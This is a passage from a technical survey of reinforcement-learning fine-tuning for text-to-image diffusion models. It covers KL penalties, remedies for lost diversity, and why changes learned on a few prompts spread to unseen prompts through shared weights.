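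The bootstrap versions of SEIKO and SQDF reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's images matched their prompts far worse and were less than half as diverse. Both methods have a KL penalty, so having one doesn't guarantee good images. Its strength and the rest of the training method matter too. The damage from PPO and SEIKO also varied widely from run to run, as their large standard deviations show.

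In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues added a KL penalty to DDPO and DRaFT and varied its strength. SQDF mostly gave higher rewards than these versions at the same level of alignment or diversity. This is evidence against those uses of KL, but hardly against KL in general, because SQDF also uses a KL penalty.

The positions on the KL penalty contradict each other less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Fan and colleagues showed in DPOK that a penalty can be better than none on one prompt. Other groups tested whether it was better than the alternatives, or whether it preserved diversity, which DPOK's two scores don't measure. None of these comparisons tests whether the penalty protects held-out prompts more or less than fine-tuning prompts.

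### Early stopping and LoRA scaling

Black and colleagues looked through each run and picked the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate, instead of using a penalty. This is sensible if the aim is a usable model, but their sample images come from these checkpoints and so show DDPO at its best. Side effects on held-out prompts may have been worse later in training. Choosing a checkpoint by eye is also hard to reproduce, and someone who looks only at fine-tuning prompts could miss damage on other prompts.

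Clark and colleagues compared three remedies more systematically, training DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 and using PickScore as the check:

- early stopping, tested by scoring checkpoints from throughout the run
- a KL penalty at the last denoising step, with a separate model for each strength
- LoRA scaling, applied after training.

LoRA scaling gave the best combination of the two scores. It is also convenient, because a user can try many strengths on one trained model, while each new KL strength requires another training run. Scaling changes the images smoothly from the pretrained style to the fine-tuned one, so a user can choose how much of the new style to apply.

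Clark and colleagues scaled the matrices of their three-reward model to 0.75 of their trained strength before generating images from HPSv2 benchmark prompts. Their HPSv2 and PickScore models, which were not scaled this way, had lost diversity and photorealism.

HPSv2 and PickScore started from the same CLIP model, so they may share some errors, and a model could then exploit both at once. In this comparison, the KL penalty applied only to the last step, whereas DPOK's covers every step, so a fuller penalty might have done better. PickScore also doesn't measure diversity, so a remedy could keep the score high and still leave every fox looking alike.

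### Newer remedies for lost diversity

The 2023 papers mostly judged diversity by eye. Kang and colleagues measured it throughout training, using the average difference between pairs of images. They also distinguished diversity collapse from semantic collapse, in which the images no longer show recognisable content. As DRaFT and ReFL raised the aesthetic score, prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. DDPO also lost diversity quickly, without reaching as high a score, so policy gradients can cause this problem even though they never use the reward's gradient.

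SQDF tries to keep the efficiency of the reward gradient while limiting the damage. It takes a noisy latent, runs one denoising step, and uses a separate network, a consistency model, to predict the finished image. It then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\gamma^{t-1}\,r\left(f_\psi(x_{t-1})\right) + \alpha\,\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\right)\right]$$

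where $f_\psi$ is the consistency model and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The discount gives early denoising steps less influence, because predictions from very noisy latents are unreliable. Without it, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but alignment and diversity dropped significantly.

SQDF also stores earlier images in a buffer and reuses them, so that training doesn't lose rare but good images. The buffer's benefit is less clear. Removing it lowered the DreamSim diversity score from 0.58 to 0.56 but raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06. The small loss of diversity may just be a result of the higher reward.

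DRIFT, the method of Liu, Li and colleagues, builds on GRPO and changes three parts of the training:

1. It generates twice as many images per prompt as it needs and trains on a closely matched half. Leaving out the outliers keeps one exceptionally high reward from dominating the update.
2. It adds random noise to the prompt's vectors, with more noise in the early denoising steps, which determine the layout, than in the later ones. DiffExp's random emphasis on words is a similar idea.
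3. It adds a reward for images that differ from the others in the same group.

Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the flow-matching model SD3.5-M with PickScore as the reward. Across their experiments, DRIFT was 4% to 81% more diverse than competing methods at equal alignment, and its alignment was 14% to 56% higher at equal diversity. Comparing methods at equal alignment is fairer than comparing their final models, because a method can look diverse simply because it has learned less.

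The third change resembles the LPIPS reward that failed for Clark and colleagues, but DRIFT compares images for the same prompt, while a DRaFT batch could contain a fox and a horse, which ought to look different anyway. Liu, Li and colleagues also spread their diversity reward over the denoising steps, using a technique meant to leave the optimal model unchanged. By their calculation, however, the rewards for one image add up to $\gamma^T d(x_0)$, where $d(x_0)$ is how much the finished image differs from its group. That is equivalent to adding a diversity bonus at the end, which would normally change the optimum. Changing the optimum may be necessary to avoid a model that draws only one image.

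These figures measure how much diversity a method keeps for a given reward, but not whether diversity differs between held-out and fine-tuning prompts. Zhang and Liu's GenEval results indirectly check diversity on held-out prompts. If Flow-GRPO had made SD3.5-M draw nearly the same image from any starting noise, allowing 32 attempts instead of one would barely raise the success rate. For attribute binding, the rate rose from 0.79 with one attempt to 0.98 with 32, so the images still varied enough that more attempts often succeeded where one failed. But the images could have become much more alike in style, lighting or composition, which an object detector doesn't measure.

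## Why a change learned on a few prompts spreads

Fine-tuning with DDPO on 45 animals also changed pictures of toasters and chairs, although Black and colleagues would have expected it to affect only the fine-tuning prompts or similar ones. Their expectation is reasonable given the training objective, because the best result for one prompt doesn't depend on any other prompt. But the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change the pictures it produces for others.

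### A separate optimum for every prompt

Take the reward objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and look at a single prompt $c$. Let $p$ be the model's distribution of images for that prompt, and let $p^*$ be the optimum from the discussion of diversity collapse, $p_{\text{pre}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z(c)$. Substituting $p^*$ into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}) = \beta\log Z(c) - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

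The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $p = p^*$. The ideal pictures of a fox therefore depend only on the rewards for pictures of foxes and on what the pretrained model draws for "fox", not on other prompts such as "badger".

The objective doesn't cover "toaster", which isn't a fine-tuning prompt. Extending the penalty for departing from the pretrained model to all prompts would not explain the spread either, because the best distribution for "toaster" would then be the pretrained one. A system with a separate generator for each prompt could reach this optimum exactly without transferring any change to other prompts.

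The fine-tuned model may apply the same formula to unseen prompts, as if it had been rewarded on them too. With a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct image by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested whether the odds rise by a similar factor across prompts by comparing SD3.5-M with its Flow-GRPO version on 398 prompts that were not used in the Flow-GRPO training.

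The odds of success rose about sixfold on average, but the factor differed widely between prompts, and chance could not explain 69% of that variation. Applying a single factor to all prompts predicted a success rate of 61.5% for the fine-tuned model, but it reached 68.0%. GenEval's reward gives partial credit, so even in theory the factor need not be exactly the same for every prompt.

The formula is least accurate for position prompts. In the GenEval tests by Zhang and Liu, the pretrained model got 1.4% of its images right on the 31 position prompts that it had failed in its first 32 attempts. A sixfold rise in the odds would bring that to about 8%, but the fine-tuned model reached 93%.

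### How an update on one prompt affects another

Write $J_c$ for the average reward on prompt $c$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on this prompt moves the weights by $\eta\nabla J_c$. To first order, the reward on another prompt $c'$ then becomes

$$J_{c'}(\theta + \eta\nabla J_c) \approx J_{c'}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla J_{c'} \cdot \nabla J_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the reward on $c'$ rises even though the model never trained on $c'$. The reward doesn't change if the gradients are at right angles, and it falls if they point in opposing directions. Zhang and Liu give nearly the same rule, but for the probability of a denoising path instead of the reward.

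The dot product takes a simple form for a single layer that computes $h = Wx$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,x^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the layer's output. For two prompts, the overlap is

$$(g \cdot g')\,(x \cdot x')$$

An update therefore carries over from one prompt to another when the layer receives similar inputs for both and similar changes to its output raise both rewards. The inputs for "fox" and "badger" are probably similar, since text encoders tend to give related words similar vectors. In a real network, the overlap is a sum over many layers, image locations and denoising steps. Optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient for each weight, so the plain dot product is only a guide.

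Zhang and Liu use the rule to explain how Flow-GRPO solved position prompts that the pretrained model had always failed. For "a dog right of a tie", the pretrained model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 images, but never in the requested arrangement. The fine-tuned model drew them side by side on a plain background. The pretrained model made similar mistakes with many pairs of objects and got left and right correct in only 21% of the images that contained both. An update that separates one pair should therefore help with other pairs.

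The model could hardly have learned this from the prompt about the dog and the tie alone. The reward for arrangement is all or nothing, and if 1% of a prompt's images succeed, a group of 24 contains no success 79% of the time. The model can still learn from such a group to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

If one common fault lies behind the position failures, correcting it should help all position prompts about equally, however badly they started. Zhang and Liu grouped the GenEval prompts by how often the pretrained model had succeeded, and found this pattern for position but not for the other five skills:

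| Pretrained successes in 32 attempts | Success rate after fine-tuning, position | Success rate after fine-tuning, other skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Prompts for a single object are another sign of sharing. Flow-GRPO's training set contained none, yet their success rate rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

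This evidence is indirect because Zhang and Liu did not measure the gradients. A direct test would compute the gradients for "fox", "badger" and "toaster" before fine-tuning and check whether their dot products predict how much each prompt's reward increases.

#### What the KL penalty does to unseen prompts

The KL penalty also acts through the shared weights. A released version of Flow-GRPO trained without this penalty drew "a purple bear" as an animal every time, while the regularised model kept drawing a toy. But all the unregularised model's images took on the same pale background, which nobody had rewarded. Its success rate also fell by more than 0.1 on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one for the regularised model. On "a white sandwich", the rate fell from 0.28 to 0.03 without the penalty and rose to 0.84 with it.

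The average success rate on these held-out prompts was almost the same with the penalty (0.91) as without it (0.92). However, *VARD* (2025), which presents another reinforcement-learning method, reports that a KL penalty raised the reward on unseen prompts after fine-tuning on HPDv2 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward. This improvement does not follow from the per-prompt optimum. The penalty may discourage changes that raise the reward on a few prompts by distorting what the model does on others.

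### A toy model

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how similarity between prompts and the type of reward could affect transfer. Let the features of an image be

$$f(c) = b + W\varphi(c)$$

where $\varphi(c)$ is a vector of length 1 that represents the prompt. Training can change $b$, which affects every image equally, and $W$, which affects similar prompts similarly. The reward is $u \cdot f(c)$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1.

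The gradient is $u$ with respect to $b$ and $u\,\varphi(c)^{\top}$ with respect to $W$. The gradients of two prompts with similarity $s = \varphi(c)\cdot\varphi(c')$ have overlap $1 + s$, and a prompt's gradient has overlap 2 with itself. Training on one prompt therefore gives another prompt $(1+s)/2$ of the trained prompt's gain. For an image-only reward, a prompt with similarity 0.8 gets 0.9 of the gain, and one with similarity 0.2 still gets 0.6, mostly through $b$.

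A prompt-dependent reward has a different direction $u_c$ for each prompt. If the directions for two prompts with similarity $s$ overlap by $o = u_c \cdot u_{c'}$, the share of the gain that carries over from one to the other becomes $o\,(1+s)/2$. With $o = 0.1$, a prompt with similarity 0.8 gets only 0.09 of the gain.

These numbers are invented, so only their order can be compared with experiments. The order matches DDPO's results for the aesthetic reward, where the gains transferred better to new animals than to everyday objects. The last figure looks much too pessimistic, since held-out objects got about two-thirds of the gain in Zhang and Liu's training run on position prompts. The reward directions for real prompts may overlap far more than 0.1, especially if many prompts share a fault.

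The number of training prompts may matter too. Suppose training uses $n$ prompts equally, with similarity $s$ and reward overlap $o$ between any two of them. For a held-out prompt with similarity $s'$ to each of them and the same reward overlap, the retained gain is

$$\frac{o\,(1+s')}{\frac{2}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)o\,(1+s)}$$

With $s = 0.8$, this gives:

| Reward | Similarity of the held-out prompt | Retained gain, 1 training prompt | Retained gain, 45 training prompts |
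|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only ($o = 1$) | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Image-only ($o = 1$) | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Prompt-dependent ($o = 0.1$) | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Prompt-dependent ($o = 0.1$) | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

An update trained on one prompt contains many changes that suit only that prompt. When training uses 45 prompts, each of those changes gets a small part of the training, while the changes that all the prompts share add up. Using more prompts also slows learning. In the third row, each step of the same size raises the reward on the training prompts only about a ninth as much as it would with a single prompt.

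The toy model is linear, so its retained gain stays constant during training. In Zhang and Liu's run, the retained gain fell from about 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7, possibly because real rewards level off. Every prompt contributes to the shared changes, so the reward from those would level off first, and further gains would have to come from changes specific to the practised prompts.

The overlap can also be negative. DRaFT's three-reward model added detail even to simple drawings. If what a user wants from a simple drawing has an overlap of −0.5 with the rewarded direction, and the similarity is 0.8, the toy model gives a loss of 0.45 for every point gained in training.

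#### Changes that nobody rewarded

Cartoon style and pale backgrounds spread without being part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses similar effects in language models with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a trait $z$ and a population that reproduces in proportion to its reward $r$, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar r} + \text{changes during copying}$$

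In the earlier example of the bear on a bike, 20% of the images were cartoons, 10% were correct, and 6% were both. The covariance is $0.06 - 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.04$. Dividing by the average reward of 0.10 gives an increase of 0.4, so the share of cartoons rises from 20% to 60% after one round of selecting the correct images.

The language-model study trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked some of its internal features. The direction in which a feature shifted was associated with its initial correlation with the reward, but features could shift by different amounts. If image generators behave the same way, a style that correlates with the reward on most fine-tuning prompts would spread easily, because those prompts all push the shared weights in the same direction.

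### When the change acts during denoising

The network also uses the same weights at every denoising step, so the gradient rule applies between steps as well as between prompts. DRaFT-1 is a good test of this because it trains only through the last of the 50 steps. The network receives the step number as an input, so training could in principle have changed only what it does at that last step.

Clark and colleagues tested this by turning on the LoRA weights for only the last few steps and using the pretrained weights before that. The images changed substantially only if the LoRA weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. Turning them on only at the start showed that the early steps mattered too. Training through one step had therefore changed how the network behaved at many others. The researchers judged this from sample images, so the size of each step's contribution is unknown.

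The rule is compatible with their gradient measurements, in which the DRaFT-1 gradient was almost at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps. DRaFT-1 can still raise the reward at such an angle because the dot product also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Suppose the full gradient is the DRaFT-1 gradient plus a perpendicular part 50 times as long. The angle between them is then about 89 degrees, yet a small DRaFT-1 step raises the reward as much as it would without the perpendicular part.

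Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off AlignProp's LoRA weights for ten denoising steps at a time. Judging by the resulting pictures, which are the only evidence, the weights in early steps mainly affected what the picture showed, and those in later steps affected its fine detail.

Bhatnagar measured the effect on 33 unseen prompts where Flow-GRPO had improved the results a lot. The fine-tuned model carried out some of the 40 steps and the pretrained model the rest:

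| First 8 steps | Remaining 32 steps | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Pretrained | 89% |
| Pretrained | Fine-tuned | 30% |

Half of the gain was reached after about 3.5 steps, when the noise level was still 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that stage, the latent contains the beginnings of a layout but hardly any detail of a dog or a tie. A correction to the layout this early could work for almost any pair of objects, which fits the idea of a fault common to many prompts. But the network reads the prompt at every step, so it could instead have learned a different correction for each pair. Fine-tuning for style may also act later than fine-tuning for layout.

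### Did the pretrained model already know how?

On prompts that don't ask for a position, fine-tuning may only steer the model towards good images it could already make. Bhatnagar had people look through the pretrained model's images for a correct one. They found one among the first three images for 76.2% of these prompts, about the same as the 75.9% success rate of a single fine-tuned image. Steering seems to explain less of the gain on position prompts, where they found one among eight images for only 51.9%, compared with 92.4% for a single fine-tuned image. One person per prompt judged the pretrained images in sequence, which may have favoured the pretrained model, but the difference on position prompts is too large for that to matter.

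The fine-tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the pretrained model did not solve in 128 attempts. The pretrained model solved ten of them when given 1,024 attempts. For such prompts, saying that the pretrained model "already knew how" means little more than that it had a nonzero chance of producing a correct image.

Bhatnagar found no sign that steering mostly corrects near misses. If it did, the fine-tuned model should succeed most often from starting noise that had given the pretrained model an almost correct image. But one automatic judge's score for the pretrained model's failed image predicted no better than chance whether another judge would accept the fine-tuned model's image from the same noise.

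Steering can still explain much of the improvement in areas other than position, and why fine-tuning needs so little data. But it doesn't replace shared weights as an explanation of transfer, because it doesn't explain why a model that learns to steer its pictures of foxes towards paintings would do the same with toasters.

Zhang and Liu's LoRA scaling experiments suggest that the steering can be a single adjustment of varying strength. On position prompts, applying 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the Flow-GRPO weights gave success rates of 0.16, 0.33, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.94. The steady rise is consistent with one correction for all the prompts, though many separate corrections could produce the same curve.

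### Does the reward model do the generalising?

The reward model can help a change spread to new prompts only during training, by applying similar standards to different prompts so that their gradients agree. A preference model such as HPSv2 can judge a picture of a toaster, but a generator fine-tuned only on animals does not use the reward model when it draws one.

Bhatnagar's prompts include a test of whether the gains extend to objects the reward cannot recognise. Of the 398 prompts, 140 used everyday objects outside the 80 classes the GenEval detector covers, so the training reward could not have scored them. The share of images that two other automatic judges both accepted rose from 67.1% to 92.8% on these prompts, so Flow-GRPO had evidently changed something that also worked for unfamiliar objects. The gain was similar on the 258 prompts with objects the detector covers, from 27.2%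 to 54.6%, but those prompts involved harder compositions, so comparing the two gains doesn't isolate the effect of new objects.

Consistent standards probably help. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 earned higher rewards on 500 complex prompts after training on the 45 animal prompts. Training on the aesthetic score, ImageReward or PickScore also usually raised all four rewards tested, including HPSv2. *SIFR* (2026) reports that three newer generators, SD3.5-M, FLUX.2 Klein and Cosmos 3 Super Text2Image, improved on reward models and prompt collections left out of training. For the same held-out prompt and noise, its method outscored two other fine-tuning methods in 80% to 92% of cases, so its advantage didn't come from a few favourable prompts.

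These results suggest that different rewards favour some of the same changes. They don't show whether a change spreads because the reward model is good or because prompts share weights, since every experiment uses both. A clearer test would give each fine-tuning prompt its own arbitrary reward, such as rewarding blue images for "fox" and red ones for "badger". The prompts would still share weights, but their gradients would conflict, so little of the gain should carry over to prompts for other animals.

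### Does fine-tuning imitate guidance?

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the prompt's effect, and it works on any prompt. A network that learned to imitate stronger guidance would therefore improve on unseen prompts and lose variety, as happens after reward fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues found a hint of this in ReFL, which trains without guidance. Adding guidance hardly changed the result, possibly because fine-tuning had compensated for its absence. Earlier research had shown that a network can learn to reproduce guided predictions without using guidance.

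Stronger guidance can't be the whole explanation. Guidance strengthens the prompt's effect on the image, but the prompt "fox" doesn't mention a small file or a painting. Bhatnagar also found little difference between guidance weights of 4.5 and 7 for the pretrained model, so stronger guidance did not reproduce Flow-GRPO's improvement.

Fine-tuning also takes effect earlier in denoising than guidance does. On the 33 prompts used to compare denoising steps, switching guidance off after the first eight steps kept 36% of its benefit, compared with 89% for fine-tuning. Guidance needed ten steps to reach half its benefit, while Flow-GRPO needed about 3.5. This comparison covers one model and one reward, and fine-tuning on a preference score might be more like guidance.

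A fine-tuned model can be used to guide another model. According to the equation behind PRDP, comparing the KL-optimal model with the pretrained one recovers the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses SD3.5-M and its Flow-GRPO versions to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has the same latent space and text encoders, without changing the larger model's weights. In a similar experiment with video generators, the guidance made individual frames more attractive and closer to the prompt while preserving motion.

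What a model learns in fine-tuning can therefore help a network with different weights. The smaller models still have to compute the right adjustment for each new prompt, and they use the same weights for every prompt.
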